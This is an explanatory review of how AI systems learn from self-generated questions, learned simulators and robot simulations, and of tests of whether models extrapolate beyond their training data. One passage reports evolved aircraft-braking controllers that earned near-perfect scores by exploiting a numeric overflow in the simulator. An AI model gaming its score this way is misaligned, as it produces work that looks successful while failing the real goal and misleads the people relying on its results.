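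One document gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the model wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the document states. Later it wrote a problem about an imaginary planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 kilometres away, and a star the size of the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star, given that the moon exactly covers it in an eclipse. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon (1,391,000/3,475), so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million kilometres. This matches the Sun's distance in the document.

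Liu and colleagues compared the methods on eleven tests, using the same starting models. The table gives the average scores for two of them.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a larger model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

SPICE also came first with two models from another family. Removing only the documents tests their effect more directly, and the smaller Qwen model scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without. Its gains also depended partly on what the documents were about. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, while with only general documents it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

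The documents may not account for all of SPICE's advantage. The smaller model reached 43.0 when a larger Qwen model wrote the questions without being trained to do so. The proposer's reward also matters. In SPICE, it is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but switched to Absolute Zero's reward, which is highest for very hard questions, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7.

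SPICE kept improving during its 640 training steps, but it used only 20,000 documents. The experiment doesn't show whether it would level off after exhausting them. If it did, its developers could give it more documents. The documents connect the model to the world only through what people have already written down, so an error in a document becomes an error in the answer key.

### Language models as simulators

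A language model can also simulate a whole environment. An agent that shops online needs somewhere to practise, but real websites are slow, change without warning and rarely let anyone undo a purchase. A second language model can serve as a text-based learned world model by reading what the agent has done so far and writing what the agent would see next.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such simulators are in five text environments. They trained small models on records of agents, mostly GPT-4o, at work and tested whether each model could predict the environment's next reply and reward. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table gives results for a trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only three examples.

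| Environment | The agent's task | Trained Qwen (% correct) | Claude with three examples (% correct) | Consistency of trained Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 99.9 | 77.0 | 96 |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | 98.6 | 73.1 | 91 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 70.6 | 49.1 | 92 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 79.1 | 56.7 | 67 |
| StableToolBench | Using software tools | 48.9 | 0.0 | – |

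To measure consistency, the researchers let an agent choose its actions inside the simulator and then replayed those actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. GPT-4o normally completed 29.4 per cent of its tasks in WebShop, but its replayed actions completed 16.5 per cent, which gives a consistency of 56 per cent. The figures in the table are averages over seven agents. StableToolBench has no consistency figure because its tasks take a single step.

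The TextWorld simulator got fewer replies exactly right than the WebShop simulator, yet it was much more useful. Several descriptions of the same room can all be correct, so many of its apparent errors did no harm. The WebShop simulator's errors were mostly in the search results. It had no catalogue, so it had to make up plausible products that an agent can't buy in the real shop.

When GPT-4o simulated WebShop, it had no information about what the shop had in stock. Its consistency rose from 56 to nearly 100 per cent when Li, Wang and colleagues began the simulation with real search results, without retraining it or teaching it more about how shops work. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, GPT-4o already had a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of a closed drawer. That probably explains part of its success there.

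How well a simulator works also depends on which agents' behaviour it was trained on. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on records of GPT-4o had a consistency of 49 per cent when used with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Replacing three quarters of the records with those of other agents raised this to 81 per cent. Weaker agents do things that a competent agent would never try, so records of competent behaviour contain few examples of what those actions lead to.

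### Training agents in a simulated web

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model of this kind to train other agents. Its system, DreamGym, reduces a web page to a short list of the things an agent can use. The simulator writes out its reasoning about what the agent's action would cause before describing the next page. It also invents new tasks based on those the agent completes only some of the time.

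DreamGym's developers argue that practice has to be varied and informative, with believable consequences, but doesn't need to be perfectly realistic. This is the adequacy standard of completeness, and their results give it some support. In ALFWorld and WebShop, they compared agents trained only in DreamGym with agents trained on 80,000 steps in the real environment. The DreamGym agents did worse in ten of twelve comparisons, often by a few points and never by more than nine. After another 5,000 steps in the real environment, they improved in all twelve comparisons and were ahead in nine.

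WebArena is a set of realistic websites that are hard to reset after each attempt. Agents trained only in DreamGym completed 9 to 15 per cent of its tasks, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for agents trained on WebArena itself. Skills learned in DreamGym's version of WebShop carried over to WebArena, and vice versa, but skills from either carried over poorly to the household chores in ALFWorld.

Chen and colleagues say that agents trained only in DreamGym use no real data. That is true of the agents, but the simulator itself learned from recordings of real environments, as Dreamer 4 did, and it retrieved similar recordings while it ran. The approach still considerably reduces the need for real interaction, because one set of recordings can support a great deal of practice.

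### What the starting models already knew

Systems described as using "zero data" start from models already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Absolute Zero's proposer could write working programs in its first round because its underlying model had learned from programs people wrote. A network with random weights would almost never produce a program that runs, so it would rarely earn a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even a badly played game of chess has a result it can learn from.

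Some of the improvement may come from using existing knowledge better. Training with Absolute Zero raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on the coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8. The version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions averaged almost the same, 46.7, after very different training. The code-specialised model reached 50.4 with Absolute Zero, which is higher than the instruction-tuned model's score. But these scores can't distinguish new reasoning skills from more reliable use of old ones.

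Pretraining also makes it hard to say how much grounding the loops need. R-Zero used no documents and no outside check, but its first questions and answers drew on facts people had observed and written down, so its early gains don't show that a model can learn about the world without data from the world. Comparing SPICE with and without documents is more informative, because both versions started from the same model. The comparison shows that outside text helped a model already trained on a great deal of text. A model without pretraining might have needed the documents far more, or been unable to use them.

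Verification and grounding also solve different problems. Running a model's program in Python can show that it returns 7 instead of 8, and R-Quest's checks can keep nonsense out of the training data, but neither could have supplied the real shop's product list for the simulated one. A model that reads real documents can still misinterpret them or write a bad question.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can discover anything new. The standard tests use questions with known answers, and the simulated shops and households imitate environments that people built. A fairer test of learning from nothing would start the same loop with an untrained network, or leave an entire subject out of pretraining and measure how much of it the model could recover.

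## Robots and vehicles trained in simulation

Robots have to handle physical objects, so they test more directly than language models whether skills learned in a simulator work in the physical world. Without precautions in training, these skills often fail to transfer. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that OpenAI trained on computer-generated pictures to judge the orientation of a Rubik's cube. When the training pictures didn't vary in lighting, materials or camera angle, the network's error was about 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, where random guesses would be off by about 127 degrees on average. Training on pictures that varied in these ways gave errors of 6.5 degrees on simulated pictures and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

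### Learners that exploit simulator errors

A simulator's errors do more harm when a learner can exploit them. In the late 1990s the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for the cables that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. A good score required low forces on the aircraft, and evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. These controllers braked so violently that they would have wrecked a real aircraft, but in the simulation the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999.

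The controllers had found a consequence of the simulator's rules that no one had computed. The discovery was about the program, not about aircraft, but it earned the same score as a real advance in braking would have. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, note that reinforcement learners are prone to exploit such quirks. Their simulated robot arm, which had to push a puck to a target, learned a trick that might have looked like one of these exploits. To make fine adjustments, it pressed on one side of the puck until the other side lifted, and then slid it. Real pucks tip too, so this trick was genuine. The learner could not tell from its rewards alone whether a trick exploited a quirk of the simulator or would also work in the real world.

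### Domain randomization

Peng and colleagues used *domain randomization*, which means training one policy in many versions of a simulator. They listed 95 properties of the robot and its surroundings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck, the delay between commands and the noise in the sensors. They gave each property a range. The parts of the arm could weigh from a quarter to four times their normal mass, and the puck's friction could be anything from 0.1 to 5. Before each attempt, the program drew new values at random. Training then looked for the policy π with the highest average reward over all these versions:

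J(π) = E_e[ E_τ[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ] ],

where e is the set of values drawn and τ is what happens when the policy acts under them. A trick that works at only one exact friction earns little on this measure. A mistake present in every version, such as Feldt's overflow, still pays.

The policy never receives the values of e, so it must either act without them or infer them. Suppose a robot must shove a puck so that it stops 50 centimetres away. A puck that leaves the gripper at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2fg), where f is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A policy trained only at a friction of 0.2 shoves the puck at 1.4 metres per second. If the real friction is 0.25, the puck stops after 40 centimetres.

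Now suppose that training covered every friction from 0.1 to 0.5, and that the policy has a memory. It first shoves the puck gently, at 0.7 metres per second. The puck moves 10 centimetres, which happens only if the friction is 0.25. The target is another 40 centimetres away, so the policy shoves again at 1.4 metres per second, and the puck stops on the target. The exact friction was a missing particular fact, but the policy could find it with one shove because it lay inside the training range.

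Suppose instead that the table slopes by three degrees and that none of the simulated tables sloped. A puck sliding uphill slows down as if the friction were 0.30, and one sliding downhill as if it were 0.20. If the policy makes its test shove uphill and then has to send the puck 40 centimetres downhill, it shoves too hard and the puck slides 60 centimetres. Both apparent frictions lie inside the training range, but no single value fits both slides. A policy that settled on one value would keep missing, but one that kept correcting itself after every shove could still reach the target without ever representing a slope. Such correction would not help if a magnet under the table caught and held the puck, because the puck would then move in a way that no level of friction produces.

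On the real arm, a policy without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 trials if it had trained with randomization, and in none of 10 if it hadn't. A policy with memory succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. When Peng and colleagues left the delay fixed in training, success fell to 29 per cent, and when they left out the sensor noise, it fell to 25 per cent. Training simulated well over a month of continuous pushing in about eight hours on 100 processor cores. Randomizing the dynamics made training about three times slower, according to OpenAI, but it meant that the simulator didn't have to match the real world closely.

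Peng and colleagues also taped a packet of crisps under the real puck. The simulation had not included the packet, but the success rate was 91 per cent, about the same as before. The packet changed the puck's contact with the table in several ways, including by reducing friction, which training had varied over a fiftyfold range. So the test probably resembles the sloping table more than the magnet.

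### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI next tried a five-fingered robot hand, which learned in 2018 to turn a block to a requested position. The hardware then changed, and when Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy in 2019, its average fell from 18.8 successful turns in a row to 4.0. Engineers had chosen the simulation's randomization ranges by hand to suit the old hardware.

Akkaya and colleagues therefore automated the choice. Their program starts with a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real hand. It picks a property, such as friction, and sets it to the edge of its current range. The program widens the range slightly if the policy does well enough there, and narrows the range if the policy does badly. The table gives the average number of successful turns, out of a possible 50, in simulation and in ten trials on the real hand.

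| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original equipment | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, changed equipment | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third policy performed slightly better than the fourth in simulation but far worse on the real hand, so a high score in simulation is weak evidence of transfer if the simulation doesn't vary enough.

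For the Rubik's cube, a standard program computed which faces to turn, and the hand turned them. Over several months the policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand completed the hardest test, 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, in two of ten trials when sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. It got at least halfway in six. When the angles came from camera images instead, it completed none and got halfway in two.

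In Jiang and colleagues' terms this was still a static simulator, because the list of properties stayed fixed while their ranges grew. People had to make the other corrections. In the original simulation, for instance, two linked joints in each finger moved by roughly the same amount. On the real robot hand, as on a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The engineers noticed the difference by sending the same commands to the real and simulated hands and comparing the movements, and they added a simulated tendon to reproduce it.

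### A racing drone and fifty seconds of flight

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone, Swift, to race through a course of seven gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. They trained its policy in simulation for 50 minutes on one workstation, then let it fly the real course for about 50 seconds in total. They measured where the simulator had been wrong instead of randomizing the drone's dynamics.

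They corrected the drone's simulated acceleration by adding a second term:

a = a_sim(s,c) + a_res(s,c).

Here s is the drone's state, c is the thrust the policy commands, and a_res is the average error at the five most similar moments in the real flights. If the real drone had accelerated about 0.5 metres per second squared less than predicted in five similar turns, the corrected simulator subtracted 0.5 from its prediction for that kind of turn. A separate statistical model reproduced the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which are more random. After further practice in the corrected simulator, Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Its best time beat the fastest human time by half a second.

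Kaufmann and colleagues also compared training methods in a simulator with more realistic air flow or noisier position estimates than in training. A policy trained with domain randomization couldn't complete a single lap in any of these conditions, while Swift succeeded in all of them. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours Swift because only its training used data from real flights. The other methods improved when given the same model of position errors, but still didn't finish the course reliably. At racing speed, a policy trained to fly a wide range of possible drones safely may be too cautious or imprecise for the actual one.

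Swift's training also relied on more real-world data than those fifty seconds. The simulator's equations for drag and lift already contained numbers fitted to earlier flights on the same track, where motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's path. The corrections didn't generalise far. Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed, and it had never practised recovering from a crash, whereas the human pilots could keep flying after hitting something at full speed.

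### Robots in 2026

Robots trained only in simulation can now beat robots trained on real recordings at some tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026) compares policies for picking up objects and putting them down, with 120 real trials each in four locations. The simulation-trained policies did better than leading policies trained on a large collection of human demonstrations with real robots. In the cleanest comparison, between two policies with the same network design, the one trained on simulated data clearly did better.

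*Zero-HLM* (2026) suggests why. Its humanoid robots have to walk to an object and then handle it. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, they succeeded in 43.3 per cent of real attempts, against 46.7 per cent after 100 real demonstrations. But simulated demonstrations are much easier to produce in large numbers, and with 800 of them the rate rose to 66.7 per cent. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, the policy trained on the larger simulated set succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the one trained on real demonstrations. It seems that a real demonstration is only slightly more useful than a simulated one, and that variety helps a great deal.

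Success rates on real hardware still vary widely. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded in 21 of 24 preliminary trials on real robot arms, though another part of the system gave it the geometry of the scene. In two of those successes, it recovered after missing its first grasp. The best of five policies in *AffordSim* (2026) averaged 25 per cent. It put a banana on a plate in four of ten attempts and hung a mug on a rack in one. The same tasks were also hard in simulation, so the low score may reflect weak policies more than the sim-to-real gap.

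Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires running the same policy in both. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) does this with a small robot arm, and every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The outcomes differed in 67 pairs of attempts, and in 57 of those the policy succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. One policy dropped an object into a bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and got pushed out of place. This error comes from an incorrect mass rather than a missing physical law, and varying the bin's mass in training would be an obvious remedy.

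Simulators are more reliable for ranking policies than for predicting how often they will succeed. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes automatically, tested five kinds of policy on seven tasks and found an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real performance. But in one example on NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* page, a policy succeeded 28 per cent of the time in simulation and 16 per cent in reality. Learned world models can also rank policies. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes how the company used a video-trained model to rank eight policies for a robot arm and checked the order against more than 16,000 human evaluations. Runway doesn't yet claim to predict absolute success rates.

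Variety in the scenes helps here as well. When the SimFoundry team added altered versions of the objects, the scenes or the tasks to training, average success on real robots improved by 17, 21 and 40 per cent respectively. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* reports that success in the real world rose from 21.7 to 75 per cent after practice in hundreds of generated scenes. That policy had already learned by imitation before it trained in simulation, so simulation alone doesn't account for the final score.

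### Driving

A driving simulator has to model other drivers, a difficulty that doesn't arise with pucks. Jiang expects that some problems involving human psychology can't be simulated accurately, and a busy junction is a likely example. Recordings of traffic help, because a world model trained on them can learn driving habits that no engineer could write down as rules.

In 2025 engineers at comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system, trained a driving policy inside a world model learned from real journeys, then used it on the road. Recordings alone are poor training data for this because competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings seldom show how to recover. In the simulator, the policy can drift and practise recovering. In February 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a more ambitious simulator, based on DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both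 camera images and laser measurements. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of video, Waymo could create scenes that its cars had hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

The car has never encountered an elephant, but people have filmed them. What the car learns from the simulated elephant depends on whether the animal moves as a real one would near traffic, and driving records contain almost no examples to check this against. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) notes that some of the most successful self-driving cars run on models trained on real driving as well as simulated driving.

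### Rebuilding the simulator from the world

World Labs published that account in July 2026, a week after the robotics company SceniX joined it. Its system records a real task, such as packing a box, and reconstructs the robot, the objects, the surroundings and demonstrations of the task as a simulation. To check the simulation, engineers run the same sequence of actions in it and in the real setting, then compare what happens. The system then generates thousands of variations in lighting, clutter, physics and camera position, and a policy trains on those.

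According to World Labs, policies trained this way routed a power cord around a refrigerator, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile, each for an hour without human help. The company doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so these results are hard to compare with others. For a task in which one arm hands a cube to another, it tested each version of the policy in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials, and the versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot.

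World Labs says that the policies used no real-world training data, but the simulator did, as with DreamGym. The policies learned from the real box's shape and the real cable's stiffness through the simulator. *ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2026) shortens the process. When the robot encounters an object it has no model of, it generates a three-dimensional model, learns in simulation within minutes how to move the object into a given position, and then moves the real object.

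These systems fill in particular facts before training. In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations* (2025), Thierauf and Scheutz also let the robot find out that its simulation was wrong. A robot arm in a toy kitchen had to move food from a cupboard to a pot, but it didn't know how the cupboard opened. A vision model identified the parts of the kitchen and roughly where they were. The handle might need to be turned or just pulled, so the robot built a simulation for each possibility.

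The robot trained in one of the simulations and learned to open the door by turning the handle. When it tried this on the real cupboard, the force at its wrist rose too high. It then ruled out every simulation with a turning handle and chose one in which the handle had to be pulled. The door opened, and an ordinary planning program handled the rest of the task.

The robot treats each simulation as a hypothesis and can test it on the real cupboard. The agent in the flat-Earthers' simulator had no comparable test. But the demonstration is small. Thierauf and Scheutz ran it in a single kitchen, made the robot choose the wrong handle first, and told it that the food was in the cupboard. They also supplied the parts for building simulations, such as hinges and drawers. If none of those parts had matched the way the cupboard opened, the robot would have rejected every candidate and reported failure.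 It would have learned that a part was missing but could not have built it.

### Uncertainty that nobody can quantify

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where we can't. The friction of an unfamiliar table is a risk in Knight's sense. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates *Knightian uncertainty* with a borrowed example, the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have estimated its probability beforehand, because describing the wheel well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

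Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning leaves out this kind of uncertainty. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward over a set of environments that somebody has to specify. Domain randomization enlarges the set, but in their view it leaves the main problem to the experimenter, who must guess what kinds of novelty the robot will face. They don't think that a network's ability to generalise solves this problem. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by size and thickness, and finds an unknown species that falls between the two groups. The network will classify it based on the mushrooms it was trained on, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone.

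They contrast this with evolution, which had no list of expected problems. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s in ships' ballast water and spread rapidly through a habitat their ancestors had never lived in. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, and those that fail die out. Each species also changes the conditions for others, so the lineages that remain have survived a long series of surprises. An engineer usually anticipates problems, trains one policy and makes many copies. If that policy can't handle some rare kind of weather, hundreds of cars may fail on the same day.

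The contrast is fair, but evolution preserves life as a whole much better than it preserves any one kind of creature. Trilobites lasted for more than 200 million years and then died out. The mussels are also a selected example, since species that fail in a new habitat rarely become famous. No manufacturer could test robots by losing most of them. As with the evolution of human intelligence, the real world determined which organisms survived, whereas a fixed simulator would only select agents that survive the surprises it contains.

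Akkaya and colleagues are more optimistic about variation. They argue that if a policy trains in so many versions of the world that its network can't store a separate solution for each, it has to learn a general way of adapting. Their robot hand provides some evidence. In simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. When they locked a random finger joint, it failed more often at first and then less, though it never fully recovered. They could also read the cube's size from the network's internal state with over 80 per cent accuracy after a few seconds of handling, although they hadn't trained the network to record it.

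The researchers then made the task harder for the real hand by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together and poking the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips each time, but they didn't count failures.

Lehman and colleagues argue that an agent trained on a fixed family of tasks may learn only to recognise which member of the family it has met and then apply a solution it already knows. The glove result fits that description fairly well, because a glove mostly changes friction and shape, which both varied in training. The tied fingers fit it less well, so the hand's adaptability probably extends somewhat beyond the listed properties, though how far is unclear. Lehman and colleagues also require more than persistence, counting an agent as robust if it succeeds in a situation nobody foresaw or at least fails gracefully. To fail gracefully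 with a cube that had one face glued shut, the hand would need to stop and report the problem, but its designers gave it no action for doing so.

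## Tests on laws and events missing from the training data

Researchers can test whether a learner can go beyond its training data by withholding something that people already know, such as the most violent hurricanes, and seeing whether the learner works it out. Putting a rubber glove on OpenAI's robot hand was an informal test of this kind. Other groups have run more controlled tests, in which they knew exactly what the training data contained.

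### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

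Researchers simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions step by step. In systems it hadn't seen before, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The network's earlier training data had not included forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. If the network had already been working with forces, it should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions were poor.

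In a larger version with ten thousand systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems, and it produced a different law for each sample. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

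Networks trained on records of the board game Othello had a similar weakness. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a position with the right set of legal moves. Their original training was only to predict the next move, and an approximate board was often enough for that.

Newton's law governed every orbit in the training data for these experiments, so it was not missing, but the network could score well without it. Training on text about the law may not be enough for a model to apply it either. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 an orbit with 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, though their training text certainly covered gravity.

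In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't accurately calculate distances or the force that depends on them. Liu's group supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

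They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough because Newton's mechanics gives the next position r(t + Δt) from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt² / |r(t)|³

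With a star at the origin, GM equal to 1 and time steps of 0.2, a planet that moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) will next be at (0.980, 0.199). A network that sees only the first two positions can't infer the orbit's curve from them alone, so it has to compute something equivalent to the star's pull to predict the third.

This is good evidence that an ordinary network can represent a force, but the setup helped a lot. The people who limited the network to two positions already knew Newton's mechanics, and they found the force inside it only because they knew to look for it. Every star in their data also had the same mass. With varying masses, the network would have needed a third position to determine how strongly each star pulls. Networks given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, so selecting networks by their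 predictions alone would have favored Kepler's method over Newton's.

### Hurricanes removed from the record

Weather records allow a harsher test because researchers can delete the strongest storms from them. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of it on weather records from 1979 to 2015.

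The researchers measured storm strength by air pressure, since stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. From one set of records, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes in Categories 3 to 5, the top three grades. For a control set, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept those hurricanes. For two more sets, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Including the complete records, they had five training sets and trained five networks on each.

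Sun and colleagues had the networks forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. Networks trained on the complete records or the control set predicted this increase about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong hurricanes, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa. When the researchers started these networks from a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

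These networks predicted ordinary weather and the paths of the hurricanes as well as the others did. Standard accuracy scores would therefore not have revealed the problem, and a forecaster would have had no warning that a prediction of a moderate storm was wrong.

The models' training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help with hurricanes. Heat from condensing water vapour drives a hurricane, and its fastest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds are much less closely related to pressure.

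Training on strong storms from one ocean helped the networks predict strong storms in another. The networks trained without only the western Pacific's strong storms predicted that every Pacific test storm would intensify, and for many of them predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. In 3 of the 13 Pacific cases, they did about as well as the networks trained on everything. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better on Atlantic hurricanes than those trained without strong storms from any ocean. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because a network can infer location from the input data and so could have learned that strong storms happen in only one ocean.

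They also checked a basic law of rotating storms. In the part of a hurricane above the friction of the surface,

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

holds approximately. Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on complete records broke this law as badly as forecasts from those without strong storms. Like Vafa's network, the successful ones made good predictions without respecting the law behind them.

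A conventional weather simulator solves equations for air and water, so it can produce a hurricane stronger than any on record if the equations imply one. Sun and colleagues suggest training networks on strong storms generated by such simulators. A hand-written simulator would then supply events that the recordings lack. This reverses the flat-Earth example, where the sailors' logbooks contained an anomaly that the simulator left out. Which source is richer depends on whether the missing item follows from rules that people already know.

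### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell on the area around Dubai in twelve hours. The records used to train three newer AI weather models contained nothing above 33 millimetres there. GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing but forecast less than 33.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The models might have extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms or learned from equally heavy rain elsewhere, which the researchers call *translocation*. Storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

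To find out, they trained GraphCast further on altered records, in which no similar storm outside Dubai produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in twelve hours. The new version still predicted the right wind pattern five days ahead, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. This supports translocation. The test is cruder than removing the hurricanes, though, because the altered records showed powerful storms producing little rain, rather than only hiding the heavy rain. That amounts to a false law, which the network learned.

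GraphCast also did badly on the heaviest rain within its training range. For five storms that each brought at least 90 millimetres, it forecast between 30 and 60, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. The rarity of such storms may explain some of the error, and blurring explains some too. A network that predicts a sharp band of rain slightly out of place is penalised twice in training, for the rain it put in the wrong spot and for the rain it missed, so it learns to spread the rain out.

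Newer systems have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, a recent AI model, predicted storm locations better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared from 2025, though it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data included a dedicated database of cyclones and which predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Neither study withheld strong storms from training, so it remains unclear how well these models extrapolate.

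### Worlds with altered laws

Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so it is difficult to withhold a law of physics from them. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an altered law in each of its 324 tasks, which cover twelve areas of physics. The agent chooses its own experiments, receives the results and has to state the altered formula. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the changes keep the units consistent, so an agent can't detect an altered law just by checking the units.

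Suppose the altered law of gravity is F = km₁m₂/r^1.5. Moving two masses from 1 metre apart to 4 metres apart then cuts the force to an eighth, rather than the sixteenth that Newton's law predicts. An agent that recites Newton's law fails, but one that relies on its measurements can find the exponent with two experiments and check the effect of each mass with a few more. In the harder tasks, the agent has to work out the law from the behaviour of a larger system that includes it.

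According to Paper Notes' *NewtonBench*, the best model in the original tests, GPT-5, found the right formula in 75.9 per cent of tasks overall and 40.3 per cent of those with complex systems. Access to code made the stronger models perform worse. These scores are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

More recent work suggests that some failures come from careless reasoning about results the agent has. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, classified the failures of a small Gemini model on NewtonBench and a set of chemistry tasks. The most common problem on NewtonBench was that the agent made claims its own data didn't support, and on the chemistry tasks that it considered too few hypotheses. In about a quarter of failures on each, the agent noticed that evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept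 the hypothesis.

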